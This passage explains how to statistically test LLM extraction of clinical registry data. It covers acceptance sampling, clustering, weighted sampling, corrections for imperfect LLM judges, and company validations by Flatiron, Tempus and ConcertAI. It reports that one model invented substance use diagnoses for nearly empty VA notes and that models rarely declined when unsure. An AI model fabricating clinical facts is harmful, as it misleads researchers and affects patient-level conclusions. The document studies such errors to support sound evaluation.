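If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn records contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. With 298 records it would be just over 5%. If the reviewers find no errors in 299 records, the registry can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the procedure, which would pass a system with an error rate of 1% or more at most one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the error rate as 3 ÷ n, here 3 ÷ 299, or about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials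 in which no patient had a side effect.

This test protects the registry from bad systems, but it also fails most good ones. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing (0.995²⁹⁹).

Manufacturers have long faced the same trade-off when they inspect a sample from a batch of parts, a practice called acceptance sampling. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A plan consists of a sample size n and the largest number of errors allowed, c. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the chance of passing as the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c errors:

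P(pass) = Σ [n! ÷ (d! (n − d)!)] pᵈ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, for d = 0 to c

Allowing one error in the same 299 records would raise the good system's chance of passing from 22% to 56%, but a system with a 1% error rate would then pass 20% of the time. Keeping that risk at 5% requires a larger sample.

| Records reviewed | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
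| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 93% | 46% | 5% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 99.9% | 77% | 5% |
| 3,140 | 22 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

Passing any plan in the table supports the same claim, that the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The only advantage of a larger sample is that a good system is more likely to pass. If the developers expect a true rate near 0.2%, 773 records are a reasonable choice, but at 0.5% they would need thousands of records. The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the batch. Drawing 3,140 of 10,000 patients breaks that assumption, but for these plans a bad system is then slightly less likely to pass than the formula predicts.

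The calculation also assumes one attempt. Suppose the team tries twenty prompts, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 299 records. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A standard correction divides the permitted risk by the number of candidates. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test twenty settings of one system on the same data. For the registry's twenty prompts, the correction lowers the permitted risk from 5% to 0.25% each, and a test that allows no errors then needs 597 records. The correction works only if nobody used the test records to create the candidates. Picking the best prompt on separate records and testing only that one usually takes less work.

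### When the system fails

A team that fails with one error in 299 records will want to review another 299. If the team then passes the system because the second sample is clean, a system with a 1% error rate has had two chances to pass, which nearly doubles its risk of acceptance to almost 10%. Some plans allow a second sample, but they specify beforehand which results lead to it and combine both samples in the final decision.

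Garza and colleagues tied their limit to fixed consequences. Each hospital stopped entering data while a second abstractor repeated its first three cases, and later one case in every 25. A hospital that exceeded the limit had to repeat the check on three other randomly chosen cases. If it exceeded the limit again, its abstractors had to retrain and pass another check before continuing. The equivalent for a language model is to revise the prompt or change the model, then test the new version on fresh records, since the developers have seen the old ones.

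Factories often inspect every item in a failed batch. The registry could likewise have people read all 10,000 records, but NIST's calculations for this approach assume that inspectors find every defect. Abstractors typically have an error rate of several percent, so they could make more errors than a model that narrowly missed the 1% limit. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses a different fallback. It lets a compressed model answer only the cases that clear a tested threshold, and if no threshold meets the risk limit, it escalates every case of that type.

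### Why 300 records run five times are not 1,500 observations

The previous section showed that a system can be wrong on the same records every time, so five runs of one record are much less informative than single runs of five records. Statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of runs per record and r is the correlation between errors in different runs of the same record. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

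With 300 records, five runs and r = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, so the 1,500 outputs are equivalent to about 1,500 ÷ 4.6 = 326 independent ones. Unlimited runs would raise this only to 300 ÷ 0.9 = 333. If all 1,500 outputs were correct, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.9% using the effective sample size, not below 0.2% as it would if all 1,500 were treated as independent. That treatment would be right only if r were zero, as in the erratic system described earlier. For the acceptance test, the registry should score one run per record, as it would in normal use, and report run-to-run variation separately.

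Fields from the same patient cause the same problem. Garza and colleagues checked 18,843 filled-in fields from only 215 infants. Treating the fields as independent gave an error rate of 3.04% with a 95% confidence interval of 2.81 to 3.30%. After adjustment for clustering, the interval was 2.21 to 3.74%, about three times as wide. This is a design effect of nearly 10, so the fields held about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. The unadjusted analysis also found a significant difference in error rates between infants who received drug treatment and those who didn't, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. Hart and Bergamaschi's 6,651 fields from 90 reports probably also contain much less information than the same number of independent fields would.

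Schwethelm and colleagues handled this better. They calculated that 171 cases per section would give a margin of error of 6 percentage points if accuracy were 80%. To calculate the final margins, they resampled whole cases instead of single items. For past medical history, accuracy per item was 95.2%, plus or minus 1.5 points. Treating the items as independent would have given a margin of about 0.8 points. Accuracy per case, which requires every item in a patient's history to be right, was only 72.8%, plus or minus 6.4 points. A researcher who needs one diagnosis per patient can use the accuracy per item, but one who needs complete histories should use the accuracy per case.

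### Finding enough rare positives

A random sample of 300 patients from the registry would include about 17 with metastases at diagnosis. Even if the model got all 17 right, it could miss up to 16% of metastatic patients at 95% confidence. That miss rate may be acceptable for the survival study but not for a study of metastatic disease. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* therefore sizes its test set by the margin of error within the rarer class.

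To get more positives without reading thousands of records, the registry can use the model's own entries to sample more heavily from patients likely to be positive. Suppose the model enters "yes" for 500 patients and "no" for 9,500, and experts review 300 from each group. They find 15 errors among the "yes" entries and three among the "no" entries.

The raw error rate is 18 in 600, or 3%, but half the patients in the sample have a "yes", compared with 5% in the registry. Reweighting corrects for this difference by weighting each reviewed record by the number of patients it represents. Each "yes" record represents 500 ÷ 300 = 1.7 patients and each "no" record 9,500 ÷ 300 = 31.7. The 15 errors among the "yes" records then represent 25 patients and the three among the "no" records represent 95, so the estimated error rate is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%.

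The same weights give precision and recall. Of the 500 patients with a "yes", 475 are correct, so precision is 95%. The model missed an estimated 95 others, so recall is 475 ÷ 570, or 83%. The recall figure is uncertain because it depends on only three errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among "no" entries runs from about 0.2 to 2.9%, so recall could be anywhere from 63 to 96%. Splitting the "no" group again would help, for example by sampling more of the patients whose files contain a billing code for metastasis. The pass marks in the table apply only to simple random samples, so a weighted test needs its own confidence interval or a separate pass mark for each group.

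### Correcting for an imperfect LLM judge

Expert review is the expensive part of all these plans. An LLM judge could compare all 10,000 entries with the records and flag apparent errors, but it would miss some errors and flag some correct entries. Suppose it flags 6% of entries, with a sensitivity (the share of wrong entries it flags) of 0.80 and a specificity (the share of correct entries it does not flag) of 0.97.

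Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the estimated error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. As a check, if 390 of 10,000 entries are wrong, the judge flags 312 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,610 correct entries, or 288, so nearly half of the 600 total flags (6% of entries) are false alarms.

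The corrected rate is very sensitive to the specificity. It would be 2.6% if the specificity were 0.96, and 5.1% if it were 0.98. The registry has to estimate specificity from expert-reviewed records, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of that estimate in their confidence interval. With 200 correct and 200 wrong entries in the reviewed set, the margin of error around 3.9% is about 3 points. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so it is better to review more correct entries than wrong ones. With 365 correct and 35 wrong entries, the margin falls to 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot, for instance ten entries of each kind, to find a good split.

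*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the records. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this assumption as a limitation of its own analysis, which applied a judge calibrated on 164 pairs of reviewers' comments to 65,704 pairs. A judge may do well on clear pathology reports and badly on long letters, so its overall accuracy depends on the mix of documents. The section on clinical summaries explains how testers establish a judge's accuracy.

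### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts with expert reviews without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts review a random sample of records, and the difference between the error rates calculated from the judge's verdicts and from the expert reviews on that sample is used to correct the judge-based rate for all the other records. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

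Suppose experts review 400 random records and find 16 errors, or 4%, while the judge flags 25 of the same records, or 6.25%. The judge's rate is 2.25 percentage points too high. The judge flags 6% of the remaining 9,600 records, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 2.25 = 3.75%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it by only part of what the judge reports:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other records − judge's rate on the reviewed records)

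The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely. In this example the best value is about 0.49, and the estimate is 4 + 0.49 × (6 − 6.25), or about 3.9%. Putting the example's numbers into the variance formulas that Chen and colleagues give produces these approximate margins of error:

| Method, with 400 expert reviews | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.4 points |
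| Expert reviews alone, without the judge | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 points |

The first two lines show that using a judge can make an estimate less precise. Plain prediction-powered inference doesn't improve precision here either, because the judge's false alarms add about as much noise as its correct flags remove. PPI++ does improve it, giving the same margin of error as about 640 expert reviews without the judge.

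Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because it stays valid when the error rate differs between the reviewed records and the rest, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A registry could then reuse an old set of reviewed records to test a new model. That assumption is doubtful if the new model makes subtler errors, since the judge may catch fewer of them. PPI++ looks like the better choice for an acceptance test, where experts can review a fresh random sample from the system under test.

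PPI++ saves a smaller share of expert reviews as errors become rarer. At a true error rate of 1%, the same judge would flag about 3.8% of entries, and nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. PPI++ would then reduce the expert reviews needed by only about 16%, compared with 38% in the example above. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 can help show that a system is far from a 1% limit, but showing that a system meets the limit still takes hundreds of expert reviews.

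## Cancer records checked against two human abstractors

The acceptance test in the previous section relies on expert reviewers, whose own mistakes can count against the model. Flatiron Health, a New York company that turns cancer patients' records into research data, designed its tests with this problem in mind. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, VALID, which JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics published in 2026. Flatiron scores each variable against expert abstraction, runs automated checks for contradictory or implausible data, and repeats known analyses to see whether the model's data gives the same results as human-abstracted data or outside sources.

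VALID's developers work for Flatiron, which sells the resulting data to drug companies and is an affiliate of the drug maker Roche. One of them, the oncologist Aaron Cohen, owns Roche stock, according to the disclosure in Cohen's *From the EHR to Digital Twins*. Flatiron Health (2026) says it puts every dataset extracted with a language model through VALID, so the company is testing its own products.

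### Comparing the model with human disagreement

Flatiron has two people independently abstract each test record. One person's entries become the reference standard, and the company scores both the model and the other person against them. The result is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose Anna and Ben each read the records of 500 patients and enter whether the cancer has progressed, and Anna's entries are the reference. Anna is wrong about 20 patients, Ben about 20 others and the model about a further 30, though nobody running the test can know this. Ben then matches Anna on 460 patients (92%) and the model matches her on 450 (90%). Someone looking only at the model's 90% would put its error rate at 10%, when it is really 6%. The two-point gap between Ben and the model equals the true difference in their error rates, because Anna's errors lower both agreement rates by the same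 amount. The gap is still an estimate, and with 500 patients its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 points.

The comparison is misleading if the model repeats Anna's errors more often than Ben does. In the last row below, Anna also made 15 of the model's 30 errors and 5 of Ben's 20.

| | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True errors in 500 records | 20 | 30 |
| Agreement with Anna, no errors in common | 92% | 90% |
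| Agreement with Anna, some errors in common | 94% | 96% |

The model now appears two points better than Ben although it makes ten more errors. This could happen in practice. Cohen says in an interview with Borfitz (2025), *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, that Flatiron used ten years of abstraction know-how to write the model's prompts, and that the model tends to struggle with the same cases as people. Ben follows the same rules as Anna, so he will also repeat some of her errors, and the scores don't show whether he or the model repeats more of them.

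Errors that Anna, Ben and the model all make don't lower either score. For example, Flatiron counts a cancer as having progressed only if a treating clinician says so. In prostate cancer, a rise in PSA, a protein measured in the blood, can show progression that no clinician has written down. Magee, Ward and colleagues therefore adapted the system to count PSA rises as well (*Customization of a Large Language Model Approach*). *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026) reports that 20 to 36% of patients, depending on the stage of treatment, had at least one progression event that appeared only in their PSA values. Under the old rule, two abstractors and a model could all have missed these events and still agreed perfectly.

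The choice of reference abstractor can also determine whether the model or the other human scores higher. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people and a GPT model picked out database names in 199 abstracts of scientific papers. With the first person as the reference, the model's F1 was 0.82 and the second person's was 0.69. With the second person as the reference, the model's F1 was 0.65 and the first person's was again 0.69. Scoring in both directions would reveal such a reversal without any more abstraction, since both people have already read the records.

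### Progression in 14 cancers and two prostate datasets

Progression is harder to extract than a diagnosis because doctors often describe it tentatively. Cohen quotes a note saying that a rising PSA "may represent castrate resistant disease". Flatiron Health (2025) tested a Claude model from Anthropic on progression events in 14 cancer types, using double abstraction. It also calculated progression-free survival, the time from the start of treatment until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. The company's announcement describes the F1 scores as similar to those of abstractors and the survival estimates as "nearly identical", but gives no figures for either. The company's summary, *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), says the model "approached" expert performance, which suggests it scored somewhat lower.

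The model did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. Cohen told Borfitz that it had trouble distinguishing the first scans of an advanced cancer from early progression. In a separate Flatiron study of breast cancer and metastatic diagnoses, recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and lower for patients aged 75 and over than for younger ones. Cohen suggests that some older patients spend the winter in Florida and see another doctor there, whose notes never reach Flatiron. Neither a better prompt nor a second abstractor could recover those notes.

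The company has published more figures for prostate cancer. Ward, Qian and colleagues, in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived ... Dataset*, describe a US dataset of 373,524 patients, with test sets of 349 to 500 doubly abstracted patients. The model's F1 was 2.1 percentage points below the abstractors' for both initial diagnosis and metastatic diagnosis, each with its date, and 0.5 points below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy ... Framework Globally*, report the same kind of comparison for a UK dataset of 13,901 patients, 587 of them doubly abstracted. The model's F1 was within 2.6 points of the abstractors' for the date of initial diagnosis and within 2.3 points for the date of metastatic diagnosis.

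These gaps are small, but neither abstract gives confidence intervals for them or states how large a gap would have led Flatiron to reject the data. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, the comparisons measure the model's performance but don't test whether it is acceptable. In the interview with Borfitz, Cohen mentions a score within five percentage points of an expert's as the kind of benchmark people easily understand. A pass mark based only on a human's score would be too lenient for a difficult variable. If Ben's F1 against Anna were 0.75, a model with 0.70 would pass, but a study that can tolerate errors in only 1% of entries could use neither the model's data nor Ben's.

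Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, used two Claude models to answer a cardiac registry's questions about 25 patients from unprocessed hospital records. Two abstractors agreed on about 98% of the 4,214 answers and settled the rest by discussion, but the models' answers exactly matched this consensus only 87% of the time. Accuracy averaged 96% on questions about medications and simple events, but 62% on four questions about timing. It was 20% for the date and time of the patient's arrival, because triage notes, ambulance handovers and billing records can all give different times. Although instructed to decline when unsure, the models declined only 1% of the questions.

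Matheson and colleagues think the hardest questions probably had a right answer, because the abstractors rarely disagreed. The overall agreement rate supports this less than it seems to. Two percent of 4,214 answers is about 84 disagreements, and the models gave at most about 38 wrong answers on timing. The abstractors could have disagreed on all of those questions and still reached 98% overall. The researchers did not record human agreement by category, but they call for someone to measure it. Flatiron's practice of scoring people on each variable would fill this gap. Matheson works for Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study and employs the abstractors.

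### Good scores for each variable, but a faulty dataset

Cohen (2025) warns in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a dataset can be faulty even when every variable scores well, because dates that are a few days off can put events in the wrong order.

Suppose a scan on 10 March shows that a man's prostate cancer has spread, and he starts a new drug on 14 March. The model records the date of metastatic diagnosis as 20 March, perhaps taken from the next clinic letter. Lhoste and colleagues accept dates within 30 days of the reference, so this date would count as correct. But the dataset now shows him starting the drug six days before his metastatic diagnosis. A program that numbers his treatments will assign the drug to the earlier stage of his disease, and a study of first treatments for metastatic cancer will leave him out. The rule in the breast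 cancer example counts a metastasis only if systemic treatment has not yet begun, so the same ten-day error would change a "yes" to a "no".

Small errors also add up across variables, as they did across the items in a patient's medical history when Schwethelm and colleagues scored whole cases. Accuracy can be lower in the group that matters to the study, such as patients taking one particular drug, than scores for the whole patient population suggest.

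The automated checks in VALID look for these problems across fields. Some contradictions are visible in a single row, such as a treatment that starts after the patient's death, and software can flag that row for a person to review. Other checks apply to the whole dataset. Lhoste and colleagues compared rates of radical prostatectomy, an operation to remove the prostate that surgeons rarely perform once the cancer has spread. The rate was 0.3% among men whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis and 15.2% among men whose cancer came back later. If the model had often put men from the second group into the first, the first group's rate would be higher. Even if every operation in the first group belonged to a misplaced man, only about 2% of that group would be misplaced (0.3 ÷ 15.2), assuming that misplaced men had surgery at the second group's rate.

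Ward and colleagues checked what proportion of patients received more than one line, or successive course, of drug treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone treatment. This proportion depends on the date of metastasis, the date hormone treatment stopped working, and the start date of each drug, so an error in any of them can change it. It was 3.3 percentage points higher in the model's data than in the human-abstracted data. They treat this difference as acceptable and don't explain it.

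A plausibility check can find only errors that make a record look odd. If the model had dated the man's metastasis 1 March instead of 20 March, the events would still be in the right order and nothing would look wrong.

### Survival curves can match when the data is wrong

For the third part of VALID, Flatiron repeated survival analyses that it had run on human-abstracted data. The table gives median survival in months, with 95% confidence intervals. Patients in all four groups had metastatic cancer that no longer responded to hormone treatment. ARPIs are drugs that block the action of male hormones, PARP inhibitors interfere with DNA repair, and taxanes are a type of chemotherapy.

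| Patients | Model's data | Human-abstracted data |
|---|---|---|
| US, ARPI as first treatment | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitor as second treatment | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| UK, ARPI | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

Hankinson, a clinical director at Flatiron, calls the US results "clinically interchangeable", but that depends on how they are used. The 0.9-month difference in the first row hardly matters for describing current care, but it would matter to a drug company trying to show that its new drug adds two months.

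Overall survival is also a weak test of the dates. The UK figures measure survival from metastatic diagnosis to death. If the model had dated every metastasis 30 days too early, median survival would have risen by only about a month, and the confidence intervals are at least six months wide. The errors that rearranged the man's treatment history would not show up in the survival figures.

The UK team also compared its data with the national cancer registry, which is useful because the registry's staff may not share the habits of Flatiron's abstractors. One-year survival for stage IV cancer was 85.4% in the model's data and 84.3% in the registry. In 2021, 18.6% of patients in the model's data had metastatic cancer at diagnosis, compared with 16.4% in the registry, a relative difference of about 13%. The model may be recording too many metastases, or Flatiron's hospitals may treat sicker patients,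 and the comparison isn't enough to tell which.

Errors can also cancel out. In *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated 365 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose median progression-free survival was about 34 months. They added errors and tested whether the resulting survival curve differed significantly from the true one.

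| Errors added | Change in median | Simulations with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Half of true progressions missed or recorded late | +13 months | 88% |
| False early progression for 20% of the other patients | −6.4 months | 57% |
| Both | +4.8 months | 16% |

The data with both kinds of error is the worst of the three, but its curve is the hardest to distinguish from the true one. Missed events make progression-free survival look longer and false events make it look shorter, so the effects partly cancel. Ackerman and colleagues note that they could cancel completely at other error rates.

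Missed and false events would not cancel out in every group of patients. Where few patients progress, there are few events to miss, so false progressions have more influence and survival looks too short. A model whose errors cancel in patients on an old drug could therefore make a better drug look less effective than it is. So a successful replication is good evidence only for patients and treatments like those in the replicated analysis. Flatiron can use its doubly abstracted records to count missed and false events separately.

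When a research team has no records with settled answers, Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints*, suggest choosing plausible ranges for the error rates with clinical experts, simulating the effect of those errors, and shifting the observed survival curve accordingly. They demonstrate this on Flatiron's myeloma data with 1,000 simulated datasets. The resulting range of survival estimates is only as reliable as the assumed error rates.

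### How Tempus and ConcertAI test their models

Two other companies that sell cancer data have published tests of their own, but neither compares the model with a person as Flatiron does.

*Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues at Tempus, 2025) compared a model with two human abstractors, who independently read the records of 222 patients with advanced lung cancer. The records averaged 248 pages each. The model's agreement with each abstractor was measured using Gwet's coefficient, which is high when nearly all answers are the same. The coefficient was 0.96 to 1 for demographic fields and 0.81 to 0.86 for the first treatment and its start date. The abstract doesn't report how well the abstractors agreed with each other, so readers can't tell whether 0.81 is worse than a second person would achieve.

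Those figures also cover only fields for which both abstractors and the model entered a value. The model left empty 10% of the fields that both abstractors had filled in. It filled in 38.5% of the biomarker fields and 4.9% of the other fields that both abstractors had left empty. Many of the extra biomarker values were results from Tempus's own laboratory. These may well have been true, but they were wrong for that field because the abstractors' rules allowed only results from other laboratories.

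ConcertAI's *Training and validation of CARAai™* describes a much larger test, covering 50,000 patients and 13 tumour types. The company used 80% of the patients for training and 20% for testing, and took its abstractors' entries as the gold standard. F1 was above 0.95 for variables such as stage, histology and metastatic diagnosis, and 0.85 for categorical biomarker results. With about 10,000 test patients, chance has little effect on these scores, but a large sample doesn't correct the abstractors' errors. Because the training and test entries came from the same abstraction process, the model may have learned some of those errors and scored higher for repeating them.

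Flatiron's design is the most informative of the three for a buyer because it indicates how much of the apparent error is ordinary disagreement between human abstractors. The results would be more convincing if someone without a financial interest in the data repeated the study.

### How often the reference standard is wrong

Double abstraction reveals disagreement but not who is right. Studies that went back to the record found many errors in the reference standard.

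In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model to extract 61 values per patient from German radiotherapy notes. For ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the values that staff had routinely entered in the study database and found that about 7.5% needed correction. This is close to the 6.57% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for record abstraction in older studies. The model matched the corrected values 83.8% of the time, so it did worse than the staff. The comparison somewhat favours the staff, since the physicist started from their entries.

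When the reference is wrong, the model can be wrong too. Among the 90 patients whose notes the researchers used to develop the prompts, 24 had a date from the model but none in the database for their ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. The date was in the notes for 23 of them, so the staff had overlooked it. But the model's date was correct for only 14, so it would have been wrong to count all 24 as model errors or all 24 as successes.

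The reference can be incomplete even when trained annotators prepare it for the test. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested software that removes identifying details from children's cancer notes. Three annotators had marked 5,322 such details in 100 notes. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these counted as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of them, mostly hospital abbreviations and building names, and found that all 49 were real identifiers. In the ten notes with the most discrepancies, marking these terms wherever they occurred raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. The annotators had therefore missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes, though the rate was probably lower in the other 90. They had settled questions by consensus instead of having two people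 mark each note independently, so there was no agreement rate that might have revealed the omissions.

Checking only the disagreements is also flawed because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a model at the Mayo Clinic determined whether 395 patients had a recurrence of their cancer or jaw damage from radiotherapy. Oncologists reviewed the 48 patients on whom the model disagreed with the experts' labels. They found the labels wrong for 30 and the model wrong for 13, and left five undecided. The review raised the model's measured accuracy on jaw damage from 84.5% to 95.2%.

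Nobody reviewed the 347 patients on whom the model and the labels agreed. If both were wrong about 3% of them, that would add about ten errors to the model's 13. The remedy is to include a random sample of agreements in the review, without telling the reviewer whether the model and the labels agreed on each case.

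## Substance use diagnoses validated without a reference standard

The cancer studies all compared the model's output with answers that people had abstracted from the records. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, tried to validate a model mostly without such answers. They ran a small Llama model on 919,783 notes about 178,467 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). For each of 11 kinds of substance use disorder, from alcohol to inhalants, the model had to copy out any diagnosis with its severity, such as "moderate alcohol use disorder", or return nothing. It returned text 622,551 times, and the researchers put these extractions through a series of checks, starting with those that needed the fewest resources.

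### Why billing codes could not serve as the answers

VA staff give each visit ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes that American hospitals also use for billing. These codes miss many patients. In *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* (Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues, 2025), human annotators found documented substance use in the discharge summaries of 690 hospital patients, but only 406 of them (58.8%) had a matching code. The share was 55% for heroin and 24% for cannabis. Part of the gap is legitimate, since a patient can use a drug without having a disorder.

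*A Comparison of Veterans with Problematic Opioid Use* (Workman, Kupersmith and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap. In two VA regions, 6,997 patients had an opioid use disorder code, while an older language-processing tool found signs of problematic use in the notes of another 57,331. The real number is probably lower, because the tool checked about 40 passages per patient and needed only one positive passage to flag someone. Even a low false alarm rate per passage would wrongly flag many patients.

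Patients are also sometimes coded for a disorder they do not have. *Validating opioid use disorder diagnoses in administrative data* (Scherrer, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes a VA study in which experts judged 29% of 90 new opioid diagnoses likely to be inaccurate. In another, chart review confirmed the diagnosis in only 58% of coded patients, although reviewers looked at just four months of notes. Some of these patients took opioids only for pain. Their doctors may have used the code for "dependence" to record physical dependence, which does not count as a disorder under DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.

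If the model finds a diagnosis and the visit has no code for it, either the model or the coding could be wrong. The FDA states in its guidance on diagnostic tests that when a new test disagrees with an imperfect standard, no statistical method can determine which is wrong.

This argument applies to whether a patient has the disorder, for which Scherrer and colleagues recommend structured diagnostic interviews. The model had the easier task of identifying whether a clinician had written a diagnosis in the note, which an expert can check by reading the note. Mahbub and colleagues object that expert annotation doesn't scale to a million notes and would have to be repeated for each new model. But the sample size for an acceptance test depends on the tolerable error rate and hardly at all on the size of the archive. In *A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable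 Phenotyping* (2026), two physicians reviewed the charts of 253 patients to decide who had opioid use disorder, and the model's F1 against their decisions was 0.774.

### Choosing the prompt on 923 annotated notes

The VA team did have a small reference standard of 923 expert-annotated notes, which it used to choose the prompt. The best prompt told the model to reason step by step and gave no worked examples. Its F1 was 0.86 counting only exact matches and 0.90 with partial credit for overlapping words. Adding one or two examples to the simpler prompt lowered the score slightly, perhaps because the examples came from notes with unusually many diagnoses.

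Partial credit penalizes errors in severity only lightly. If the right answer is "severe alcohol use disorder" and the model returns "mild alcohol use disorder", three of the four words match and the F1 is 0.75.

Both scores are probably too high because the same notes shaped the prompt. If the team had held back 300 of the 923 notes, it could have used them to test the finished system, including all the filters described below.

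### Phrase rules

The first filter used only the extracted words, keeping an extraction if it contained at least one phrase from an inclusion list, such as "disorder", "abuse" or "remiss", and none from an exclusion list, such as "history", "denies", "rule out", "years" or "treat". Rules like these work badly on whole notes, where the same words occur in many contexts, but they are easier to apply to a short extract. The filter removed 81,368 extractions, or 13%.

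The rules also remove correct diagnoses. The team's earlier study, *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2025), counted a disorder in remission as a valid diagnosis if the clinician was still assessing it. "Alcohol use disorder, severe, in remission for 3 years" would qualify, but the rules remove it because it contains the word "years". The exclusion list also contains "mg", "patch", "gum" and "lozenge", which often appear next to a diagnosis when the patient is receiving medication. That may be why the rules removed 22% of the opioid extractions and 19% of the nicotine ones, but only 6% of those for cocaine.

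Mahbub and colleagues treat the number of removed extractions as an estimate of how many extractions were spurious. That would be reasonable if the rules rarely removed a genuine diagnosis, but they report no check of this. An expert could check by reading a random sample of a few hundred removed extractions alongside the clinical notes they came from.

### Grounding by embedding similarity

The second filter checked whether the remaining extractions had any basis in the note. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 for a perfect match. The software moved a window of the same length as the extraction through the note one character at a time, compared each window with the extraction, and kept the highest similarity. Checking "severe alcohol use disorder",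 which has 27 characters, against a 2,000-character note takes 1,974 comparisons. The software removed the extraction if the highest similarity was below 0.65.

This step removed 9,457 extractions, which brought the total to 14.59%. The share varied widely between substances.

| Substance | Extractions | Removed by phrase rules | Removed by grounding | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 261,037 | 29,692 | 1,708 | 12.0% |
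| Nicotine | 87,046 | 16,446 | 943 | 20.0% |
| Cocaine | 65,796 | 4,066 | 1,025 | 7.7% |
| Opioids | 63,123 | 14,123 | 1,057 | 24.0% |
| Hallucinogens | 2,875 | 682 | 682 | 47.4% |
| Caffeine | 1,567 | 480 | 406 | 56.5% |
| Inhalants | 1,332 | 334 | 425 | 57.0% |
| All 11 categories | 622,551 | 81,368 | 9,457 | 14.6% |

The high shares for the rarest substances come partly from notes that were almost empty. When a note contained little more than "consult completed" or "see admission note", the model sometimes invented a diagnosis for every substance. At the loosest threshold the team tried, 0.50, grounding removed 400 caffeine extractions and 400 inhalant extractions, which suggests that both sets came mostly from the same few hundred notes. A few hundred invented diagnoses made up almost a third of the inhalant extractions but would be a tiny fraction of the 261,037 alcohol extractions.

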